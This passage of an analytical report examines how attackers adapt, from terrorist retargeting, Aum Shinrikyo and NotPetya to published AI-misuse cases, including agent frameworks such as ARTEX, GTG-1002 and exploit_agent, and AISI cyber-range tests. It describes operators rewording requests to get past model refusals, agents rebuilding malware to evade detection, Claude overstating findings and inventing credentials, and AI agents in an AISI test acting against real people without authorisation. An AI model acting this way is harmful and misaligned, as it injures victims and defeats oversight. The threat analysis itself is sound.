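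Worldwide counts also cannot show that the people who stopped hijacking aircraft were the ones who began taking hostages elsewhere, because some other group may have become more active for its own reasons. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) came closer to testing retargeting by following only groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. Some kinds of attack replaced the old ones, but in other cases the detectors also reduced attacks on targets they did not protect. Retargeting is thus common enough that defenders should expect it, but it is not inevitable.

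Terrorists can also change when they attack. After the United States bombed Libya in 1986, attacks on American and British targets rose and then fell back within months. Sandler attributes this to terrorists bringing forward attacks they had planned for later. This kind of adaptation changes when people are harmed, but not necessarily how much harm they suffer in total. He thinks reducing terrorists' resources works better than protecting one kind of target, because a group with less money and fewer people has less to redirect.

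### Aum Shinrikyo's failures

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had resources that few terrorist groups could match, with thousands of members, plenty of money and several trained scientists. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried repeatedly to kill people with biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows it killed nobody with them. It had more success with the nerve agent sarin. An attack in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 killed eight people, and one on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen and injured thousands. Even these attacks killed far fewer people than the cult wanted to kill.

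Aum had an aim, persisted for years and had the means to try again. It was an adaptive controller, but a poor one, largely because it had trouble diagnosing its failures. A bomber soon knows if a bomb has not gone off, but when a biological attack has no visible effect, the attackers may not be able to tell which of many things went wrong, or whether victims will fall ill later. In 1993, for example, the cult released a strain of anthrax that was harmless to people, and it could not work out the cause of the failure just from seeing that nobody had fallen ill.

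The cult's structure made this worse because it gave sensitive work to a small circle of loyal members, who could not ask outside experts for help without exposing themselves. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, directed the programme, and followers who regarded him as holy could not easily tell him that his plans were failing. Although Aum, one of the groups in RAND's study, had scientists, it was short of both the knowledge and the open-mindedness that learning requires. Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned former members for a 2011 study of the cult, also emphasised hands-on skill.

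Aum adapted more successfully by putting more effort into chemical weapons than by trying to correct its biological programme. It could change weapons without knowing exactly why the biological ones had failed. As with the move away from hijacking, the attackers only had to notice that one method was unpromising and have another available.

The police also cut the campaign short. The cult rushed the subway attack because it expected a police raid. Police searched its premises two days after the attack and arrested Asahara in May. Members attempted further attacks that spring, but the cult could no longer rearm on anything like the same scale. The arrests had also removed the people who had learned from five years of effort.

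### A worm that nobody steered

NotPetya is the strongest counterexample to the pattern in the cases so far, which suggest that harm depends on people who keep attacking. On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released this program through an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. It spread from computer to computer without further instructions and made their data unusable. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the data. It quickly reached companies far outside Ukraine, including the shipping firm Maersk, which estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million. The White House assessed the total damage at more than $10 billion, a figure that former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to *Wired* in 2018.

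Nobody had to watch the worm's results or choose its next victim, and it did most of its damage before engineers could respond. Its makers may not have wanted all of that damage, since the worm also spread to Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. If people had steered the attack, they might have reduced the total damage by keeping it inside Ukraine.

Criminals who run ransomware by hand work more slowly, and they respond to each victim. In February 2024, an attacker working with the ransomware gang ALPHV used stolen login details to enter the systems of Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments. The attacker spent nine days moving through the network and copying data before locking the company's files. Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth, paid a ransom of $22 million. The gang's leaders reportedly kept all the money, and a second gang then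 tried to extort the company again with the same data. UnitedHealth said the attack cost about $3.1 billion in 2024.

The gang had also responded to a police operation by choosing more vulnerable targets, which a worm does not do. After American authorities disrupted its websites in December 2023, its administrator encouraged the gang's partners to attack hospitals. By late February, healthcare organisations had become its most common victims, according to an advisory from the FBI and other US agencies.

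| | NotPetya | Ransomware run by people |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of victims after launch | Automatic | People choose and change targets |
| Response to defenders | None | New targets, methods and partners |
| Time to do the damage | Mostly hours | Days or weeks per victim, repeated for years |
| Loss figures | More than $10 billion in total | About $3.1 billion for UnitedHealth alone; about $814 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024 |

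The last figure comes from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, which put ransom payments in 2023 at $1.25 billion. Payments are only part of the damage, so they can't be compared directly with the estimate for NotPetya. Ransomware losses in 2024 would match NotPetya's if victims as a whole lost about 12 times what they paid. UnitedHealth lost roughly 140 times what it paid, but most victims probably lost far less in proportion. Over several years, ransomware criminals have very likely done more damage than NotPetya, though none of their individual attacks has an established cost as high.

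The people behind NotPetya also adapted between attacks. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian intelligence officers over a series of operations that included attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016, NotPetya itself, and an attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics. Experience from the earlier operations may help to explain why the worm's makers could build and place it so effectively, but the attack needed no human direction once it had begun.

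### When adaptation adds to the harm

Adaptation after launch matters most when defenders have time to respond before the harm is complete. The Taliban's bombs killed a few people at a time over many years, so each new countermeasure would have saved many lives if the insurgents had not adapted to it. Ransomware also spreads its harm over time, because locking one company's files leaves thousands of other companies that defenders can still protect. NotPetya's makers had much less to gain from reacting to defenders because one release reached so many victims so quickly.

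Even when attackers have time to adapt, they need to be able to tell what went wrong or have another method ready. Insurgents could see whether a bomb had exploded, and hijackers could turn to kidnapping, but Aum could learn little from a biological attack that had no visible effect. In several of these cases, adaptation mainly kept defenders from reducing the level of harm. Increases in total harm came at least as clearly from more people attacking more often as from adaptation.

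Campaigns with weapons that could not learn outlasted many defensive measures, which supports part of the objection to the fire-and-forget view. But NotPetya is a counterexample to the stronger claim that very large losses require someone to keep directing the attack. An attack can cause such losses without further direction if it spreads widely enough before defenders react.

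## What have people running AI-enabled campaigns learned and changed?

Most of the misuse campaigns that AI companies catch resemble hand-run ransomware more than self-spreading malware such as NotPetya. A person chooses the victims, looks at the results and decides what to try next. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which ban the accounts and publish reports on some of the cases. The companies can see what an operator asked a model to do, but they often can't see what happened to the victims, so the harm tends to be the least certain part of each case.

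### A malware developer caught early

The ScopeCreep operator hid malware in a fake copy of a popular tool for video-game players. Most of the feedback in this case was about the code. When part of the program failed, the operator showed it to ChatGPT and asked for a repair, then came back with a new account to ask for the next feature. One repair was to the part that messaged the operator whenever the malware infected a new computer. Without those messages, the operator could test the program but could not easily tell whether it was reaching anyone.

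The operator used each account for only one improvement, which looks like an adaptation to OpenAI itself, since no single account would reveal the whole project. OpenAI's detection system found the accounts anyway. OpenAI thinks the operator used ChatGPT to work faster, and that this let the company notice the malware at an apparently early stage. OpenAI does not say how long each improvement took or name any victims. Some samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, so the malware was probably in circulation. The operator clearly learned how to make the code work, but there is no sign that they learned anything from attacking people with it.

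### From one victim to the next

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals large amounts of data and threatens to publish it unless the owner pays. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several suspected affiliates who used Claude. Their tools and habits differed, but they had all noticed that what they stole from one organisation could get them into others.

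One French-speaking affiliate collected 1.8 million Android apps and had software search them for access keys that developers had left inside by mistake. The software checked which keys worked and sorted them by type. Most of the affiliate's confirmed breaches started from this search or a similar one of developers' accounts.

Another affiliate concentrated on companies whose software many other companies use. It broke into one such provider, took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers, then spent about 34 hours copying login tokens (which keep a user signed in) for more than 40 organisations. In a separate intrusion of the same kind, an attacker took data from thousands of organisations.

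The affiliates moved quickly inside each victim's network. One went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours, and another breach went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Moving between victims took longer. One attacker stole a victim's key for using AI models and used it for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed another company. The key's owner paid for the AI, and the activity appeared to be the owner's.

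The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. They also reached an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic gives no total for ransoms or other losses, so readers can't compare the losses in these cases with the $3.1 billion that one ransomware attack cost UnitedHealth.

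The affiliates left some of the adapting to Claude. They often understood little about a victim's systems, so they gave it a general goal and let it work out the details. In the theft from the 200 customers, AI agents did nearly all the work. Software also did much of the work for GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group in the same report, and in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. But across the cyber cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step.

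A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 switched to attacking AI companies after breaking into hotel-booking and financial technology companies. The attacker had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data of one earlier victim. After finding a method that worked against AI companies, the attacker tried it on about thirty of them in about four days, with small changes for each. Like the adaptive attacker in the three-route example, GTG-50020 found an open route and stayed on it, but could also use it against new victims. Anthropic does not say how many of the thirty attacks succeeded. The attacker's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and more than a dozen attempts to get it by different methods all failed.

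Attackers can also prepare for how defenders will respond. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. This required guessing correctly what the defenders would do, but no feedback from them. The activist also used stolen data, including national health identifiers, to build a search engine that let anyone look up people connected with a political movement, and those people remain exposed even if the activist never attacks again.

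### A scam that adapted to each victim

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation, very likely based in Cambodia, that offered Indonesian men a fake dating service. Advertisements led the men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent them on to Telegram. There, automated messages and staff using ChatGPT persuaded them to pay for increasingly expensive "tasks".

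The scammers used ChatGPT to produce daily reports on the men they targeted, listing how far the scam had progressed with each man, which staff were working on him, and his "kill" value, their estimate of how much they could take from him in a final payment. Once a man had paid as much as they expected to get, they blocked him and closed the case. One fake letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. That is about $1,200, although OpenAI's report converts it to $12,000.

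This feedback loop could repeat once a day for each victim, and it responded more to the victim's money and trust than to any defence. Adapting probably raised the takings, because demanding the same sum from everyone would have meant asking too little of some men and frightening others away. The chatbot also sent men to Telegram through a tracking link, which the managers could have used to count how many went on to the next stage. But OpenAI does not describe the managers changing their methods in response to the figures, so the evidence that they adapted to individual men is stronger than the evidence that they improved the scam over time.

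OpenAI estimates that the operation likely defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest that they made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. The scammers used ChatGPT for translation, persuasion and paperwork, but OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were a key reason men responded at all.

### When the model refuses

Some operators have adapted to refusals by AI models. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. According to OpenAI, the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and used AI models that the operators ran themselves.

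Others changed their requests when Claude objected. Anthropic banned a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who produced propaganda for a local radio station and used Claude to score the staff's articles. When Claude objected that the scores rewarded political loyalty, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, a label that could have led the security forces to act against them. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources. This let the operator continue, but the new version was less dangerous to the people they had wanted to name.

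A model's refusal gives an operator unusually good feedback because it arrives within seconds and often includes a reason. Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, could wait for days after releasing a biological agent and still not know what had gone wrong. But operators can learn from refusals only how to get an answer from the model, not whether the resulting propaganda will persuade anyone.

### How far influence operations spread

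Covert propaganda does harm that is harder to measure than stolen money. OpenAI and Anthropic rate it on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far the material spreads beyond the accounts that first post it. Ben Nimmo, who now works at OpenAI, published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020.

| Category | How far the material travels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform | Fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics |
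| 2 | It appears on several platforms without reaching a wider audience, or reaches one on a single platform | About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency |
| 3 | It appears on several platforms and reaches some real audiences | A fake research institute in Israel |
| 4 | News media outside social platforms carry it | Articles that Iranian operators placed under false names |
| 5 | Politicians or celebrities repeat it or respond to it | A Russian campaign in Latin America |
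| 6 | It leads to a change in policy or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None that OpenAI has reported |

The scale measures reach, not belief or damage. A government's denial of a rumour shows that officials noticed it, but not that anyone believed it. A campaign could also seriously harm a few people and still be rated in the lowest category.

Both Russian operations in the table used a research organisation as a front. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) exposed the International Burke Institute. Its website claimed famous scholars such as Noam Chomsky as experts and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, and most of those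 posts received few views. Related Telegram channels did better, and generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

One of the operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT for Russian summaries of the Telegram channels' activity, so somebody was probably keeping track. OpenAI does not describe any later change of method, although the website had existed for about 18 months. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, found the site still publishing about a week after its exposure. She considers its reach modest and the effort to build a credible institution more notable.

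OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes the Latin American operation. The operators ran the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many based on original research.

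The operation's most striking success was a hoax in Peru. The operators posed as education officials and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Some schools complied and sent photographs. The operators then said they had placed stories about the events in Peruvian and Polish media, and OpenAI confirmed that such stories had appeared. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), one Polish report prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

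Each step of the hoax produced material for the next, but the operators may have planned the whole sequence in advance. In Bolivia, they were more clearly reacting to events. According to *OpenAI*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, they spread a fake recording during anti-government protests in May, in which a supposed water company official said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

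This was the first operation OpenAI had placed in Category 5. None of the five influence operations it reported in May 2024 had scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The contrast does not show that propagandists have learned from earlier failures, because different groups ran the operations and a single success does not establish a trend. There is also no established link between the two fake institutes, so the second may not have been an improved version of the first.

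The Latin American operation most likely spread further because its operators got schools, newspapers and politicians to carry the message, whereas the Burke Institute relied mostly on its own accounts and channels. AI is unlikely to explain the difference, because the Latin American operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports and less often to generate fake material.

An Iranian operation in the same October report offers a better comparison because the same operators tried both approaches. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that about a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 of these articles, which put this part of the operation in Category 4. The operators also used ChatGPT to write social media comments, which typically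 drew only single- or double-digit numbers of likes, views and replies.

The first known article dates from July 2025, and the articles became more frequent after war broke out between the United States and Iran in 2026, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) notes. The operators seem to have responded to events, or to a client who wanted more articles. These accounts do not show that the operators moved effort from comments to articles because the comments were failing.

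### Feedback that misleads

Operators do not always tell decision-makers what they know about a campaign's results. The Russian operators in Latin America took credit for events they had not caused and asked ChatGPT to help find incidents in their target countries that they could claim. The Iranian operators' internal reports used what OpenAI called a "deceptive calculation" of their impact on social media.

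Some of these claims are hard for even outside investigators to judge. The operators in Latin America claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had linked the story to Politology, another Russian network. Lautman notes that OpenAI could not tell whether one organisation was behind both operations, so the claim may have been true.

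The three-route example can show how much false reports might reduce an attacker's successes. Suppose that a manager chooses the routes and relies on a subordinate's reports. With honest reports, the manager expects 3 successes in 4 tries. If the subordinate reports every success but also reports half of the failures as successes, and the manager believes every report, the manager stays too long on routes that are shut. The expected number of successes is then 4 if the first route is open, 2.125 if the second is and 0.75 if the third is, for an average of about 2.29. If the subordinate reports every failure as a success, the manager never leaves the first route and the average falls to 4/3, the same as for a schedule fixed in advance.

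Lying about half of the failures therefore removes just over 40% of the benefit of feedback, and lying about all of them removes all of it. The example leaves out that false reports could also help a campaign last longer, even if it learns little, because superiors who believe it is succeeding may keep paying for it.

Accurate figures can also make an operation look more influential than it is. The YouTube channel of Stop News, a Russian-origin operation, had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI (2025) found no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that news media had cited them. The operation's main account on X had 172 followers. A year earlier, OpenAI had put the operation in Category 3, largely because of apparent "information partnerships". Investigators revised their assessment of the operation's impact, so a propagandist with a quota to meet could easily misjudge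 it too.

### What the companies can and cannot see

OpenAI and Anthropic choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical misuse. The published cases can therefore show that certain kinds of adaptation happen, but not how common they are. The companies also have commercial reasons to emphasise threats they detected and stopped.

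Detection creates a second bias, which could make operators look less competent than they are. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped get the Russian operators caught. Operators who don't paste their internal reports into a company's chatbot are harder to find, and some may also be better at learning from failure.

Each company sees only what people do with its own models. If an operator switches to another company's model, or to one that runs on their own computers, the first company's record stops even if the campaign continues. Anthropic also says it can't observe an influence operation directly once the material is published, and must then rely on public sources and other companies. It may therefore see somebody revise a message without seeing what prompted the revision. Brandt wants AI companies to report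 regularly, as social media companies now do, which would let outsiders follow an operation over time and across platforms.

Criminals were stealing data and extorting its owners long before they had Claude, but accounts of these campaigns rarely compare what happened with what would have happened without AI. Anthropic tries to judge "uplift", the additional harm people did because they had AI, and concludes that individuals ran campaigns that had recently required teams. That is plausible given the speed of the ShinyHunters thefts, but it rests on the investigators' judgement of what such work used to require.

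OpenAI observed that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. This comes closer to a controlled comparison because AI wrote all the posts, so the use of AI can't explain the difference. OpenAI thinks the main cause was how popular the accounts that posted them already were.

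## What changes when software takes over part of the adapting?

The ShinyHunters affiliates who gave Claude a general goal handed over some of their decisions and kept others. An attacker has to decide things at three levels:

- **Aim and targets:** what the attack is for and whom to attack, such as stealing money from a particular company.
- **Plan:** the steps that should achieve the aim, such as approaching the company through a supplier.
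- **Tactics:** what to do from one moment to the next, such as how to respond when a login fails.

The gang from the opening example decided all of this itself and used the model for wording. Software can now make many tactical decisions and some planning decisions, while people still mostly choose the targets.

### How a fixed model adapts within a task

The gang changed the model's prompt by hand after seeing what happened to its emails. An agent framework (software that lets a model plan, use tools and act on results over many steps) updates the prompt automatically. The framework gives the model a goal, the model proposes an action, and the framework carries it out and adds the result to the next prompt. If the action failed, the next proposal can take the failure into account, even though the model's weights stay the same.

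Attackers have made heavy use of ARTEX, a framework that a developer published in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), the operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* explains that ARTEX keeps one record of its findings about the target and another of its attempts. A planning agent reads the record of attempts and chooses a task. A second agent does the task and updates both records, and the planning agent chooses again.

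This kind of adaptation lasts only as long as its records do, but attackers can save those records. Anthropic describes GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about fifty organisations and saved its target lists, instructions and progress so that each session could resume in the middle of a campaign. Some of the group's research continued while the operators were away.

Newer models are also better at using feedback within a task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested whether models could complete whole simulated attacks, which required them to plan, adapt and recover from failures. The average success rate was 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

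### Four decisions that people kept

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built a framework around Claude Code and used it against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

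People chose the targets and decided when to move from examining a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details to go further, and which data to take. Between these decisions, the framework kept track of the attack and based each new request on what earlier ones had found. The software therefore handled the tactics and much of the plan, while people kept a veto over the plan's most important steps. The figure of 80 to 90% measures only the share of the work, so someone who did a tenth of it could still have made every decision about whom to harm.

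Those approvals took little time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to use it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Skipping the review would have saved the attackers at most 10 minutes out of 70, or about 14%, assuming a reviewer was available as soon as Claude finished. Automation let them attack more targets at once. A person who spends 10 minutes reviewing each hour of AI work could keep seven attacks going, or 25 if each review covers four hours of work.

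As models get faster, attackers have more reason to drop human review. If the AI's part of the loop took five minutes, a ten-minute review would take up two-thirds of the total time.

In 2025 they also had a good reason to keep it. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The Russian operators in Latin America sent their superiors false claims of success, but here the false reports came from the software that was also choosing the next step. A false password would fail as soon as someone tried it, but an exaggerated view of a stolen document's value could last much longer. Anthropic considered such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

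### Software that responds to defenders

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report, went further by automating its response to defenders. AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if one did, changed and rebuilt the malware until none did. People had previously run this feedback loop themselves, but now they mainly refined the instructions that drove it.

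The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Microsoft had separately concluded that AI helped conduct a significant part of the group's operations, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine*.

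Detection used to slow attackers down because somebody had to rewrite the malware. Anthropic argues that automation shifts this burden to defenders, who may now need longer to write a new detection than attackers need to evade it. Anthropic qualifies this with "at least in theory" and doesn't report how long a rebuild took. The security company ReversingLabs says it had identified the malware weeks before Anthropic's report. ReversingLabs has a commercial interest in this claim, and catching some versions does not show that it would have caught the next ones. But the agents could respond only to detections that were visible to them, so a defender who detected the malware without revealing it would not have triggered a rebuild.

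### An attack that nobody approved

In September 2026, Google's threat analysts said they had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Attackers had come close, though. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who used AI to plan, build and run a campaign in under six hours, stealing thousands of login details.

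On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that analysts had found a framework called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, the framework used newly released software patches to find flaws, wrote code to attack them and launched the attacks without human involvement. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*) that this was the first case her group had identified in which an attacker automated all three steps.

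Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google's report distinguished this attack from fully autonomous ones, in which no stage involves people. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months.

"No human in the loop" also makes exploit_agent sound more flexible than it probably was. Someone had decided beforehand that it would look for flaws in popular web applications, and had apparently fixed the order of its steps. Evidence from the server suggests the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. GTG-1002's framework needed human approval at several points, but between them it could apparently change its plan more freely. Removing human approval therefore makes an attack faster but not necessarily more adaptive.

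| Case | Aim and targets | Plan | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | Mostly software, with people approving major steps | Software |
| GTG-20006 | People | People designed and refined the workflows | Mostly software, including rebuilding malware |
| exploit_agent | People, at least in outline | Apparently fixed in advance by people | Software |
| ARTEX | The operator sets a goal | Software | Software |

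### Fast but conspicuous

The frameworks can be very quick. A Chinese state-aligned group using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. In another case, an AI agent went from its first search to taking data in five minutes. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* reports that in one ARTEX campaign, attackers usually took about four hours to go from the first compromised account to deep access, though the fastest took 15 minutes.

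AI agents also make mistakes. In one intrusion that @IT describes, several agents seem to have overwritten each other's work and revised their steps when errors appeared. Other attempts failed because the attackers lacked the necessary permissions or security software blocked them.

The faster attacks are also easier to detect. The Chinese group's attack produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, at up to 2,900 a minute. Google says the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached the same conclusion. Both expect later tools to be harder to detect.

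The three-route example shows how speed and noise work against each other. Suppose that defenders shut every route 12 hours after the attacker begins.

| Time per try | Number of tries | Best chance of at least one success | Average successes, fixed schedule | Average successes, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 6 hours | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 hours | 4 | 1 | 4/3 | 3 |
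| 1 hour | 12 | 1 | 4 | 11 |

In the original example, feedback did not improve the attacker's chance of a first success, but speed does, because a faster attacker can try all three routes before the defenders act. Speed also makes feedback more valuable by leaving more tries in which to use what the attacker has learned. The advantage depends on how many tries the attacker can make before the defenders respond. If the noise of hourly attempts leads them to shut every route after one hour, the fastest attacker gets only one try and does no better than the slowest.

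So far, AI has mainly changed the speed and scale of real attacks. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the NCSC's annual review for 2026 found that none of the AI use it had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack.

### What separates the riskiest attackers

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 of the accounts Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse, choosing those whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the threat the person posed, the AI's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

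Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used had a similarly weak correlation of 0.27. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues therefore concluded that orchestration matters more.

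The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than one might expect from the number of accounts. The strongest marker measured was the use of AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that did this scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. But this marker only shows what attackers used AI for and doesn't measure how well they linked the steps. The case for orchestration rests largely on GTG-1002, and partly on a prediction that more attackers will work the same way.

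The score also counts the AI's contribution, so attackers who let AI do more of the hands-on work would tend to score higher whether or not they did more damage. The study does show that knowing an attacker's skill is a weak substitute for looking at how they use AI. The most adaptive uses were uncommon. Only 6.5% of the accounts used AI to move around inside a network, while 69% used it to develop tools such as malware. The study ended in March 2026, before attackers had ARTEX.

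### The UK institute's test

A stronger demonstration of adaptation within a task came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026. Its researchers had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. They told the models to gain administrative control of one part of the network and let them decide how to do it.

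Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's underlying success rate is still somewhat uncertain, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

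GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on AISI's cyber range test took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. In April, the best model it had tested completed an easier network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

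Besides trying known methods, the models formed hypotheses about why something had failed, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Aum Shinrikyo was bad at this kind of diagnosis, but it also had less information to work with than the models did, because computers usually report errors immediately.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's usual protections, and the software lacked recent security updates. Because of a setup error, the models began with more access than intended, though without login details. The network was small, and had automated security software but no people or AI systems to respond to an intrusion. Other conditions may have held the models back. They had no internet access, and the institute thinks a bigger budget, better supporting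 software or a human guide could have improved their results.

The models adapted to obstacles but never to an opponent, because nobody at the simulated company changed anything in response to their attempts. The Taliban's bomb-makers, by contrast, had to find a new trigger after the coalition jammed the old one. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh stresses that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, since many are less secure than the simulated one.

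### A static model in an adaptive system

The term "static AI tool" still describes the models in these cases reasonably well, because their weights did not change during use and their goals came from the people who set the tasks. It does not fit a model combined with a framework and a record of past results. That system is an adaptive controller because it responds to what it observes, even though people set its goals.

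This is a problem for the first premise of the fire-and-forget argument, which says that a static AI tool will not try to stop people from containing the harm because it has no lasting aims. GTG-20006's agents did not need lasting aims to work against containment, because the group had given them that job.

An attacker who releases a harmful program and never looks at it again could now also leave an agent framework running, with instructions to change the program whenever engineers block it. The attack might then keep adapting without the attacker until the money runs out, an AI company bans the account, or the agents meet a problem they can't solve.

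Some of those limits are getting weaker. Black Engineer reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded an ARTEX campaign in which agents used stolen access to AI models to look for more access to steal. The exploit_agent framework could use models running on the operator's own computers, where no AI company can ban the user. Haigh expects that during 2027 anyone will be able to download models with abilities comparable to Astra's.

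However, the people behind the espionage campaigns stayed involved and did more than set a goal. GTG-1002's operators had to mislead Claude about the purpose of the work before it would cooperate. They checked its claims, and appear to have passed their access to other teams once they had collected the intelligence they wanted. GTG-20006's operators refined the workflows when needed. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced state groups still have an edge in long, sophisticated operations against particular targets.

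Software has also begun to influence the choice of targets. GTG-10007's operators chose the sectors to examine, but their system used each round of findings to expand the list for the next round. This was within the task they had set. In a more troubling case, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation.

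## Does an adaptive controller explain how severe a catastrophe becomes?

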